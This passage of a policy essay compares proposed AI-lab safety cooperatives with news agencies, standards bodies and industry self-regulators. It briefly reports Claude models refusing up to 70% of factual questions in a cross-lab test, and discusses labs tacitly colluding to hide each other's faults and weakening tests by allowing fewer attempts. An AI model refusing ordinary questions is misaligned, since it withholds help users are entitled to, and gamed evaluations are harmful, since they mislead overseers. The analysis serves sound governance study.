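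Exclusion wasn't good for AP as an organisation. United Press started in 1907, and a large part of its market was newspapers that AP had shut out. In Le's simulations, United Press would have had 40% fewer members by 1924 if the law had banned AP's exclusive territories from the start, and it would probably have closed. A single owner who wanted AP to stay dominant might therefore have let more newspapers in. But AP's members made their money from their own newspapers, and each gained more from a local monopoly than from a weaker United Press. Investor ownership didn't prevent exclusion either, since United Press, which investors owned, had more than one client in fewer than 2% of its markets.

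Labs would be similarly tempted to make membership a mark of safety and then keep new companies out. A start-up that had to tell its customers it had failed to get into the safety body would be worse off than the *Chicago Sun*, which could still buy news elsewhere.

### When members leave

AP's problem now is keeping newspapers as members. Poynter (2014), a journalism institute, reported that AP had cut its rates by 30 to 40% since 2008, and guessed that Reuters, a rival agency, charged at most half as much as AP. AP once required members to give two years' notice before leaving, according to Adweek's *Associated Press Keeps Making the News Cheaper*.

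In March 2024 Gannett and McClatchy, two newspaper chains that together published more than 230 outlets, said they would stop using the Associated Press's journalism, the AP reported. Gannett, the country's largest chain, was also the one best able to manage without a cooperative. It planned to rely on its own network of more than 200 newsrooms and signed a deal with Reuters for international news, according to Straight Arrow News' *Media pays AP for news content, but Gannett, McClatchy cut ties*.

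Two years later AP offered buyouts to some of its American journalists. *AP says it will offer buyouts* (Bauder, 2026) reports that big newspaper companies by then supplied only 10% of AP's income, and that another chain, Lee Enterprises, wanted to end its contract early. A representative of Lee had sat on the committee that approved AP's accounts for 2011. In May 2026 AP laid off 20 journalists, according to *AP Lays Off 20 U.S. Journalists in Restructuring* (Media Confidential, 2026).

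However, AP's managers told Axios that it was profitable and that its revenue from technology companies had roughly tripled in a few years (*AP plans staff cuts, restructuring amid broader business shift*, 2026). AP has also set up a separate charitable fund for local news. In October 2026 the fund announced that it was giving 200 newsrooms AP's election coverage, with support from Google, Microsoft and several foundations (Editor and Publisher, *AP Fund for Journalism expands election resources to 200 local newsrooms nationwide*, 2026).

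Newspapers therefore elect the board of an organisation that earns most of its money elsewhere. AP now has OpenAI and Google as customers and also reports on them. This conflict of interest is milder than in a lab cooperative, because the two companies are a small part of AP's business and don't choose its directors.

AP survived the loss of its largest members because it had found other customers, which a lab cooperative might not be able to do. If one of six equal members leaves, the other five have to pay 20% more, compared with less than 0.1% more when one of 1,200 leaves. The cooperative also no longer sees what happens at that lab. Each lab could therefore win large concessions by threatening to leave. Like Gannett, a large lab with a good safety team of its own would have the least to lose.

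### Reuters, the Canadian Press and UPI

Paul Julius Reuter founded Reuters in London in 1851 as a private business. Britain's provincial newspapers took control in 1925 through their cooperative, the Press Association. In 1941 the head of Reuters resigned after concealing from the board an understanding with the British government. Later that year the national newspapers bought a share, and the owners signed a trust agreement promising that Reuters would never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction, and would stay independent and free from bias.

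By the early 1980s Reuters made most of its money from banks, which paid for its market prices and trading screens. Its newspaper owners held stakes that had become very valuable, and in 1984 they floated the company on the stock market. To protect the principles of 1941, they gave a body of trustees a single "founders share", which would let the trustees outvote all other shareholders if anyone tried to take control of Reuters. A separate rule stopped any shareholder from holding 15% or more.

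A shared AI body could use the same device to raise money from investors or labs without letting them rewrite its purpose. But the history of Reuters shows its limits. When the Canadian company Thomson bought Reuters in 2008, the trustees waived the ownership cap, and the Thomson family ended up with about 53% of the combined company. The family promised to uphold the principles, and the trustees may well have been right to accept, but their decision shows that a cap can be waived for an attractive enough buyer. A founders share also doesn't prevent hidden income. Reuters reported in 2020 that the British government had secretly funded some Reuters news services through the BBC in the 1960s and 1970s, while the promises of 1941 were in force.

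The Canadian Press, founded in 1917, was a newspaper cooperative like AP until 2010. The large Canwest chain left in 2007 and built its own news service, and Sun Media, another large chain, followed. The remaining members were responsible for a large pension shortfall, and in 2010 the Canadian Press became a for-profit company owned by three publishing groups. The other newspapers became ordinary customers. This fits Hansmann's view that a few owners can settle their differences more easily than many.

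United Press merged with Hearst's agency in 1958 to form United Press International (UPI). The agency belonged to investors, who rarely earned much from it. E. W. Scripps, who founded United Press, calculated that his newspapers had paid several hundred thousand dollars more than AP membership would have cost, but he still thought it worthwhile because it gave them "freedom from the temptation of one huge monopoly". His successors sold UPI for a token sum in 1982, and it went bankrupt in 1985 and again in 1991. While it lasted, editors could check AP's account against a second one. Credibility may depend on having such a rival as well as on who owns the main supplier. Evaluators of frontier models seldom get to check one another's evidence.

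### Reports about oneself

A newspaper that bought AP's reports wanted them to be accurate, because it printed AP's mistakes under its own name and readers might find a better version of the story in another paper. A lab that bought an evaluation from its own cooperative would be paying for a report about itself, and its customers would have nothing to compare the report with.

AP's coverage of its own buyouts is a small example of an organisation in this position. Bauder, who works for AP, reported plainly on the job cuts and the loss of its big newspaper customers. But AP does not disclose how many journalists it employs, even in its own coverage, so the article relied on an outside estimate of 3,700 staff.

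AP's election service, which counts votes and declares winners, is probably the closest thing it does to evaluation. Bauder reports that ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN signed up for the election data in 2025. The calls matter a great deal to the candidates, and most viewers can't check them on the night. However, the candidates don't own AP, and election officials publish a full count within weeks. If a lab-owned cooperative wrongly passed a dangerous model, the mistake might go unnoticed for years.

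Rivalry might, however, keep the labs honest once, because each lab would like to see its competitors' models fail, much as a Republican newspaper would have complained about a report that favoured Democrats. It is less likely to work year after year between the same few companies.

Suppose two labs test each other's models every year and always find a serious fault. Publishing the fault is worth 3 to the lab that found it and costs the other lab 10. The results for each lab are:

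| | Rival publishes | Rival stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab publishes** | −7 | +3 |
| **Lab stays quiet** | −10 | 0 |

In a single year, a lab does better by publishing whatever its rival does. Over many years, both do better by staying quiet. A lab that breaks the silence gains 3 once and then, if its rival retaliates for good, loses 7 in every later year. If d is the value it puts on next year's result as a fraction of this year's, breaking the silence doesn't pay as long as

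3 ≤ 7d / (1 − d), or d ≥ 0.3.

Most companies care about next year far more than that. Two labs wouldn't need a secret agreement, since each could notice that the other was being gentle. With six labs, silence is harder to maintain because any one of them can end it. A cooperative makes silence easier to maintain, because the members can settle on a gentle approach when they choose the director and set the budget.

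### What the labs already do together

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 generally behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, so they made fewer false statements but were less useful. The Claude models were also worse than o3 at resisting some attempts to get around their safety training.

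Both labs published unflattering facts about a competitor, and some about themselves, which is more than a sceptic might have expected. But it was a single exchange, and the models were already on the market, so no launch depended on the results. Each lab also relied on the other for access, and an evaluator shouldn't have to depend on a competitor's goodwill. Earlier that month, *Wired* had reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, while promising to keep access open for safety tests.

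The labs also have a standing organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit trade association funded by its members' fees. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Together with philanthropic donors, the founders announced a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. Membership is open to companies that build frontier models and can show a commitment to safety. In 2025 neither xAI nor any Chinese lab belonged, so even a perfectly run Forum would have covered only part of the industry.

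In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Such sharing is the part of AP's cooperative model that transfers best. The labs pool facts they all need and keep their trade secrets, just as newspapers pooled routine local news and kept their scoops. A false or incomplete warning may harm the lab that receives it, so members have good reason to want accurate reports from one another.

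Outsiders get much less from this. The Forum publishes general guidance on safety practices but not the reports its members exchange, so outsiders can't tell whether a lab submits all its serious cases or leaves out the embarrassing ones. AP's members would have noticed if a newspaper hadn't reported a fire in its own town, but a lab may be the only one that knows about a failure. The Forum also doesn't grade its members' models. If it started to, and the members voted on how strict to be, the standard would tend to settle near what the median lab wanted.

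### What antitrust law allows

A lab cooperative would also bring together most of the industry's leading competitors, the kind of arrangement antitrust law is meant to police. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses. The legal risk would depend heavily on what the labs do together.

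Exchanging information about safety carries relatively little antitrust risk. In a 1920s case that Crane discusses, the Supreme Court condemned an association of hardwood producers for circulating details of its members' prices and output, though Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes objected that the Sherman Act "did not set itself against knowledge". Crane doubts that the scheme would be illegal today, because it dealt with past sales, was open to the public, and covered an industry with many firms. A lab cooperative couldn't rely on the last two points, since it would have few members and would keep much of its information secret. Its best protection is the subject matter, because a warning that a certain trick defeats a model's safeguards contains no information about prices. A report that also revealed a launch date or how much computing power a lab had would be riskier, but independent staff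 could remove such details before passing it on.

Agreeing not to launch a product is much riskier legally. An antitrust lawyer would see a cooperative that blocked a member's launch as a group of competitors keeping a rival's product off the market. A safety justification might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Labs would face a similar difficulty if they defended a joint pause by arguing that racing each other made AI unsafe.

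A case of this kind began on 18 September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, since American law doesn't punish competitors just for saying or doing similar things. But even a weak case can make a company's lawyers nervous about joint safety meetings. If a cooperative's board discussed how fast its members should develop AI, the minutes would be far better evidence of an agreement than public speeches.

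Labs disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering talks on safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that labs need not wait for one to work on safety. In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on whether an exemption is needed. Most experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

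The best argument for an exemption is that uncertainty discourages useful cooperation. The threat of triple damages may keep a cautious company from sharing what it could lawfully share. But an exemption would also protect a small group of powerful companies from the law that stops them from excluding newcomers. AP's owners had convinced themselves that choosing their own associates was a basic right, and they changed their rules only after a lawsuit. In *Read All About It*, Silberstein-Loeb (2014) draws the more hopeful lesson from the news agencies that cooperation "need not be anticompetitive", as long as someone regulates it.

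Congress and regulators can help without granting a general antitrust exemption. The Newspaper Preservation Act of 1970 let competing newspapers share printing and business operations but required them to keep separate newsrooms. Under another law, companies that notify the government of a joint research project face only single damages if a court later finds that they broke antitrust law. Regulators can also say in advance whether they would challenge a plan. These measures should be enough for labs that want to exchange warnings or develop tests together, and Congress could separately pass a law to protect a supervised self-regulator. But if labs need permission to jointly delay or block a launch, someone other than the labs should have the final say on each decision, because a pause that protects the public may also help whichever lab is ahead.

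## Who writes the tests, and the record of standards bodies

Competitors can lawfully write safety standards together, as long as others have a real say in the result. By the mid-1980s, more than 420 private organisations in the United States had issued about 32,000 standards, according to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*. The people who write standards for AI tests could help or hurt a lab without ever seeing its models, so it matters who they are and who can outvote them.

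### How a consensus body works

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approves other organisations' standards as American National Standards if those organisations have followed its rules. It doesn't write standards itself. Under those rules (ANSI, 2025), anyone with a direct and material interest in a subject can take part. A standards developer can't require people to join an organisation before they vote, and can't use high fees to keep them out.

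A committee called the consensus body votes on each standard, and the standards developer sorts its members into interest categories. The developer must consider at least producers, users and a general-interest group, and can add others, such as insurers, testing laboratories and the directly affected public. A member's category normally depends on who employs or sponsors them. Under ANSI's traditional criteria, no category should hold more than a third of the seats for a safety standard, or a majority for any other standard.

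These limits affect whether producers can block a standard. In ANSI's example of consensus, a majority of the members take part and at least two-thirds of the votes, excluding abstentions, are in favour. On a safety committee of 30, producers could hold ten seats. If all ten vote no and the other 20 members vote yes, the standard just passes. If three of those 20 abstain, it fails, with 17 votes out of 27. On a committee of the same size that doesn't deal with safety, producers could hold 15 seats, enough to block any standard. A body that writes AI tests should therefore class all its tests as safety standards from the start and discourage abstentions.

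The developer publishes each draft for comment, answers every relevant objection in writing and reports the unresolved ones to the committee, whose members can then change their votes. Anyone harmed by a procedural failure can appeal, first to the developer and then to ANSI. Some of these protections are weaker than they appear. A committee that lacks balance must try to recruit more members but doesn't have to succeed, and nobody has to check whether one interest dominated the process unless someone complains in writing. An AI body would also have to decide how to classify, say, a cloud company that buys a lab's models and owns part of the lab.

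A finished standard is voluntary until a legislature, an insurer or a customer requires it. Many do, which gives companies a good reason to interfere in how standards are written.

### A letter about boilers

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers, which 46 states and all ten Canadian provinces had written into law by 1984. The code requires heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because they could otherwise explode. Texas A&M University's *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp*, a case study for engineering students, describes how the dominant maker of these devices, McDonnell & Miller, used the code against a newcomer, Hydrolevel. In 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer with an electronic cutoff. Some versions had a short delay so that ordinary turbulence in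 the water wouldn't keep switching the fuel on and off.

McDonnell & Miller's vice-president for research, John James, also sat on the ASME subcommittee for heating boilers. That April, James and the company's head of sales had dinner in Chicago with the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who agreed with them that the code ruled out a delay. James then drafted a letter asking ASME what the code meant, without mentioning Hydrolevel, and Hardin suggested changes to it. The ASME official who received the letter got thousands like it every year, and sent it to Hardin, as chairman of the relevant subcommittee, to answer, which he did.

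Because Hardin treated the answer as an "unofficial communication", he didn't have to consult the rest of the subcommittee. But it went out on ASME's stationery, signed by an ASME employee. It said that a cutoff must act immediately, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product. By the time Hydrolevel found out and asked for a correction, James had become chairman. He stayed out of the subcommittee's discussion but helped draft its reply, which upheld part of Hardin's answer.

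Hydrolevel eventually went bankrupt. It had sued ASME, McDonnell & Miller, and Hardin's employer, and the last two settled. ASME continued to fight the case, arguing that it had gained nothing from what its volunteers did for their own benefit. In *American Soc'y of Mech. Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that ASME was liable for people who appeared to speak with its authority. The Court reasoned that if ASME were liable only for acts it had approved, it would do best to know as little as possible about what its volunteers were doing. ASME later settled for $4.75 million.

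ASME had a consensus procedure for writing its code, but one person could answer a letter about what the code meant. After the case, ASME required at least five people, instead of two, to review each interpretation. It also began publishing its replies to unusual questions every month and tightened its conflict-of-interest rules. An AI test standard would constantly raise questions of interpretation too, and someone who could answer them in private could change the standard without a vote. For example, a lab might ask whether it has to repeat the tests after a small update, or whether a model passes if it refuses a dangerous request but complies when the user rephrases it.

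### A meeting packed with steel

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the National Electrical Code. When the U.S. Supreme Court considered a dispute about the code in 1988, many states and cities were copying it into law with little change, and many insurers refused to cover buildings that didn't comply. The dispute concerned conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls. Nearly all conduit was steel until a subsidiary of Indian Head began to sell a plastic version. An NFPA panel approved plastic conduit for the next edition of the code, but a simple majority of the members at the 1980 annual meeting could still reject it.

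Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill that meeting. They recruited 230 people to join NFPA and vote against plastic. Allied alone recruited 155, including the wife of a sales director. The companies spent more than $100,000 on membership fees and expenses, or about $435 a vote. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and how to vote, and none of the recruits spoke in the debate. Plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. Without the recruits' votes, it would have won by 390 to 164.

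Anyone who had been a member of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) for 30 days could vote, according to the transcript of the oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation vs. Indian Head, Inc* (1988). NFPA's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies had "circumvented" its rules but hadn't broken them. A balanced panel would not have helped, since the deciding vote took place on the floor.

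Indian Head sued Allied, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. Allied replied that it had merely been lobbying, which companies may do together without breaking antitrust law. It said that because so many governments adopted the code, influencing NFPA was the best way to influence them. Seven of the nine justices rejected this defence. They said Allied was free to argue its case to NFPA with accurate evidence, but it risked liability when it packed the meeting with voters who shared its financial interest. Obeying the association's rules was no defence if those rules failed to guard against such bias. The two dissenters pointed out that the steel companies could have told legislators the same things without risking antitrust liability.

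The jury accepted that Allied partly believed plastic conduit was unsafe, and there was scientific evidence that it might give off toxic fumes in a fire. The NFPA allowed the conduit in buildings under three storeys in 1984 and in all buildings in 1987. A lab that lobbies for a test its competitor will fail may be equally sincere. A standards body can control who votes more easily than it can judge motives.

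Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *What happens in Vegas…(well, not this time)* (2005) reports that by 2005 NFPA members had to wait 180 days before they could vote, and votes at the meeting were only recommendations to a Standards Council. These rules make packing a meeting slower and less useful, though NFPA may have had reasons other than the lawsuit for them. IAPMO's *Assembly Consideration Session Voting* sets a one-year wait for votes on plumbing codes.

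Attendance is still low enough that a group could win by packing the meeting if floor votes were final. One motion in 2026 passed by 128 votes to 73 (NFPA, 2026), so 56 recruits voting against it could have reversed the result. Trade groups also still tell their people how to vote. The fire sprinkler industry association's *2026 NFPA Technical Meeting Voting Guide* (NFSA, 2026) recommended voting for a motion that would require sprinklers in more buildings. This is ordinary persuasion, and it does little harm when a separate council makes the decision.

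### Microsoft's file format

International standards bodies usually vote by country. In 2006 Microsoft wanted the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt Office Open XML (OOXML), the new file format for its Office programs. Some governments had begun to demand open formats, and ISO had already approved a competing one, OpenDocument. Ecma International, an industry standards group, approved OOXML and submitted it to ISO's fast-track process. National standards bodies then had five months to review more than 6,000 pages and vote.

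To pass, OOXML needed support from two-thirds of the countries with participating status, and no more than a quarter of all votes could be against it. About ten countries upgraded to participating status shortly before the vote. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, most of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee at the last moment and voted yes. A Microsoft employee had emailed partners suggesting they would get marketing support in return, which Microsoft described as one person's mistake. The rules allowed companies to pay the fee and join just before the vote, and the Swedish institute annulled the vote only because one company had voted twice.

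OOXML narrowly failed in September 2007, with 53% of participating countries in favour and 26% of all votes against. Countries submitted about 3,500 comments. In February 2008, delegates met in Geneva for five days to consider roughly a thousand proposed responses to them, and settled most in one batch without discussion. Enough countries then changed their votes for OOXML to pass, with 75% in favour and 14% against. Norway's standards institute voted yes although most of its own technical committee disagreed, and 13 of the committee's 23 members later resigned. ISO and its partner organisation rejected appeals from Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela.

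Microsoft's opponents also lobbied, led by IBM, which backed OpenDocument. The outcome may have been useful, since a published description of the format made it easier for other companies' programs to open Office files. But the process gave outsiders little reason to believe that the countries had judged the format on technical merit. ISO let each country decide who sat on its national committee, so a limit on any one interest would have had to apply in dozens of committees.

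The reforms were modest. Over the next few years, the joint committee that had handled OOXML replaced much of its separate rulebook with the one ISO used elsewhere, but it kept a fast track. An international AI standards body that gave each country one vote would face the same problem, because a lab could fill a small country's committee for little money.

### What insurers paid for

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began with money from insurers, who had to pay for fire damage. In 1893 they hired William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The next year he opened a laboratory with their support and $350 worth of equipment. It became Underwriters Laboratories in 1901, sponsored by the fire insurers' national association. Manufacturers paid fees for its tests and safety labels, and within about 20 years of its founding those fees covered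 its costs. UL became a nonprofit in 1936.

Insurers funded UL, and they lost money when a test was too lenient. Suppose testing a lamp properly costs $5,000, and a bad design would cause 100 fires that cost insurers $2,000 each. The test is worth paying for, from the insurers' side, if more than one design in 40 is that bad. A manufacturer, by contrast, loses a product whenever its lamp fails the test. Insurers could also make manufacturers submit to testing by refusing to cover buildings that contained equipment without a UL label.

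Insurers may be too strict, because they have less reason to object when a safe product fails a test. They also don't always resist manufacturers. Hardin, who helped McDonnell & Miller at the dinner in Chicago, was a vice-president of an insurance company that specialised in boilers. He may simply have thought that a delayed cutoff was dangerous, but customers of the competing device had no way to know whether that was his reason.

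Fires were also common enough for insurers to learn from their claims whether products with a UL label caused fewer fires. Insurers could check AI tests in the same way for ordinary failures, such as agents that delete a customer's files. But catastrophes would produce almost no claims to learn from, their losses could exceed any policy's limit, and insurers could exclude them from coverage.

In 2012 UL moved its testing business into a for-profit company that the nonprofit owned. That company, UL Solutions, joined the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. UL Standards & Engagement, the nonprofit that writes UL's standards, raised about $950 million by selling shares and kept voting control. Standards and testing are in separate organisations, but the nonprofit still benefits financially when standards require more tests, because the extra business raises the value of its stake in UL Solutions.

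### Separating specifications, tools and evaluation

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, also want to separate the funding. Vinh Nguyen was chief AI officer at the US National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI advisor at the government's standards institute. With Kat Duffy, they propose dividing the work into three functions. One group, funded only from outside the industry, would write the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The labs would pay for shared testing infrastructure. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest pairing RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

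The labs' money might go through MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of technology companies and universities. It runs MLPerf, a set of tests that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Companies run the tests themselves and inspect one another's results before publication. MLCommons also publishes AILuminate, which grades chatbots on their answers to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard. It therefore has experience getting competitors to agree on software and procedures, which is most of what shared infrastructure requires. Nguyen and colleagues would also have each lab commit funding and access to its models together in a multi-year agreement, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either.

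This is an improvement on the company-pays model, in which a lab chooses and pays its own assessor, but the boundary between specifications and infrastructure is hard to maintain. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. Testing software that allows one attempt will usually miss this, while software that allows 50 independent attempts will record at least one success about 92% of the time. A lab engineer might choose the smaller number to save money. The specification would have to set the number of attempts, the tools the model can use and how graders treat partial success, and its writers would need to know that such settings matter.

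Many of the people with this knowledge work for labs. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector. Thurnherr and colleagues offer nine criteria for finding test developers who are both capable and suitable, and a lab will often be capable but not suitable. ASME had this problem with James, who played a leading role in writing the part of the boiler code that McDonnell & Miller used against Hydrolevel. But outsiders working alone might write a test that every new model already passes, or miss a dangerous ability that a lab has seen but hasn't announced.

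ANSI would admit the labs but limit their votes. Nguyen and colleagues want no money from AI companies to influence the specifications. Taken literally, this condition would exclude anyone on a lab's payroll, and perhaps former employees who still own shares. It would also rule out some obvious donors, since several large funders of AI safety research were early investors in Anthropic. Government money would be easier to find, but the government would then need to stay out of the technical decisions.

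The Supreme Court's distinction between arguing and voting suggests a better compromise. Labs could propose tests, criticise drafts and answer technical questions, while independent staff made the decisions and published their reasons. The staff would still miss some information, because engineers tend to say less in formal submissions checked by lawyers than they would as members of a working group. Some confidential meetings could help, if the staff published who attended and what the staff changed afterwards.

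Confidentiality is another reason to separate the functions. ANSI's process depends on public drafts, but a lab could train a model to pass a published test, and some questions about biological weapons would be dangerous to publish. A public specification could say what kind of ability to test for, how many attempts to allow and what to report. The evaluators would keep the questions secret and replace them when they became too easy for models.

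That would also help with speed. Indian Head's subsidiary first proposed its plastic conduit to NFPA in 1978 and waited nine years for approval for use in all buildings. If a consensus body took even three years to approve a set of test questions, models would long since have acquired the abilities being tested. Nguyen and colleagues similarly prefer to certify processes and continuous monitoring rather than one model's score on a particular day.

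However, labs without a vote might ignore the specification. Steel companies fought over the electrical code because it determined what builders could install, and a new AI standard would have no such force at first. A law, an insurer or a large customer would have to require it. American electricity companies help write reliability standards for the power grid, but federal law requires them to comply.

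## What industry self-regulators have achieved

Until 2007, American electricity companies did not have to follow the grid standards they helped to write, and those that ignored them paid no fine. The standards came from what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which the companies set up in 1968 after a blackout across the north-east. On 14 August 2003, several power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees while the local utility's alarm software was down. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint government inquiry found that the utility had broken several NERC standards, and its first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory.

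The nuclear, chemical and brokerage industries have also tried to police their own members. This is harder than writing good standards, because a self-regulator has to catch and correct the companies that usually fund it.

### Grid standards before and after they became law

Congress made NERC's standards enforceable in 2005, and the first 83 took effect in June 2007. NERC's board is independent of the industry, but power companies and other users of the grid vote on each standard. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to deal with a problem but can't write the standard itself. The 2005 law allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and in 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout. Electricity users pay for NERC through charges that FERC approves.

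North America hasn't had another blackout on the scale of the one in 2003, but this is weak evidence that compulsory standards work. The 1965 and 2003 blackouts were 38 years apart. If such failures happened at random about once every 38 years, there would be a 55% chance of going 23 years without one, even if nothing had improved.

A self-regulator that can fine its members may still leave a known danger to their discretion, as NERC did with cold weather in Texas. In February 2011, cold knocked out many of the state's power plants. Staff at FERC and NERC recommended that owners protect their plants against the cold, but NERC issued voluntary guidance rather than a standard. Ten years later, a worse cold spell shut plants down again, often for the same reasons. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and more than 200 people died. Binding cold-weather standards began to apply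 in 2023.

### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

The chemical industry relied on persuasion. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of the American public had a favourable opinion of chemical companies, down from 30% in 1980, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. The industry's main trade association therefore required all its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme with six codes covering more than 100 management practices.

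The codes listed areas for companies to work on but set no targets. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose its own target and might comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reported that the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

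King and Lenox tested whether this soft approach worked. They used the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) yearly figures on toxic emissions from individual plants to compare members with non-members from 1987, before the programme began, to 1996. Their sample had 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so those amounts counted equally.

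Large plants emit more than small ones, and some branches of the industry are dirtier than others. For each plant i in year t, King and Lenox therefore estimated the emissions E* that were typical of its size and branch, and scored the plant on the difference from its actual emissions E:

RE(i, t) = E(i, t) − E*(i, t)

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than its peers. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by size. The company had improved if its score fell from one year to the next.

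Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme started, and in one analysis they then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, this gap was no longer statistically significant. The results therefore suggest that members didn't improve faster, but don't establish that membership held them back. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and fell faster after 1990 only because non-members sped up. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier, and the study's models explained little of the variation in improvement.

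A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants between 1988 and 2001. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants, although a second method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large.

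Who gets hurt may explain the difference. An explosion can kill a company's own workers and wreck its plant, while emissions mostly harm other people. A voluntary code for AI might be similarly uneven. Labs would have good reason to follow advice on how to keep their models from being stolen, and less reason to spend money on reducing risks to other people.

The trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, eventually accepted outside checks. From 2005 every member had to get an independent certificate for its management system and renew it every three years. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), Andrew King welcomed the change and reported early signs that members were managing toxic chemicals better.

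Studies covering more years found little benefit. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) compared 1,460 plants between 1995 and 2010 and found no significant effect of certification on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li and colleagues suggest that plants were already taking the safety measures that served their own interests. Another possible reason is that auditors certified how a company managed its emissions, not how much it emitted. A lab could similarly earn a certificate for having a good procedure for dangerous-capability tests, regardless of the results.

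### INPO: grades behind closed doors

The nuclear industry's self-regulator has a much better reputation. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to police itself as well as obey the government. Within two months, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in detail as a possible model for the oil industry. INPO then covered 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 utilities. The utilities' chief executives made up most of its board, and each utility paid according to how many reactors it owned. INPO spent about $99 million a year. It matched industry salaries so that its inspectors would know at least as much as the people they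 inspected.

INPO inspected each site every two years. About a third of the 20 or so inspectors were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write and review their report. INPO now also monitors plants between visits. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO executive Jeff Place explains that a utility can compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry.

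INPO grades each nuclear site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president meets with only the chief executives and shows them every site's grade. Any executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 leads to a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. About 40% of sites had a 1, and INPO congratulated them by name at a larger dinner. One former nuclear executive compared this to winning an Academy Award.

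Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own jointly, also charges less for sites with top INPO grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else and would risk losing its cover, and as of 2011 none had tried.

These pressures could still take years to work. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors correctly reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987. The company's leaders kept their jobs until 1988, when INPO helped force them out.

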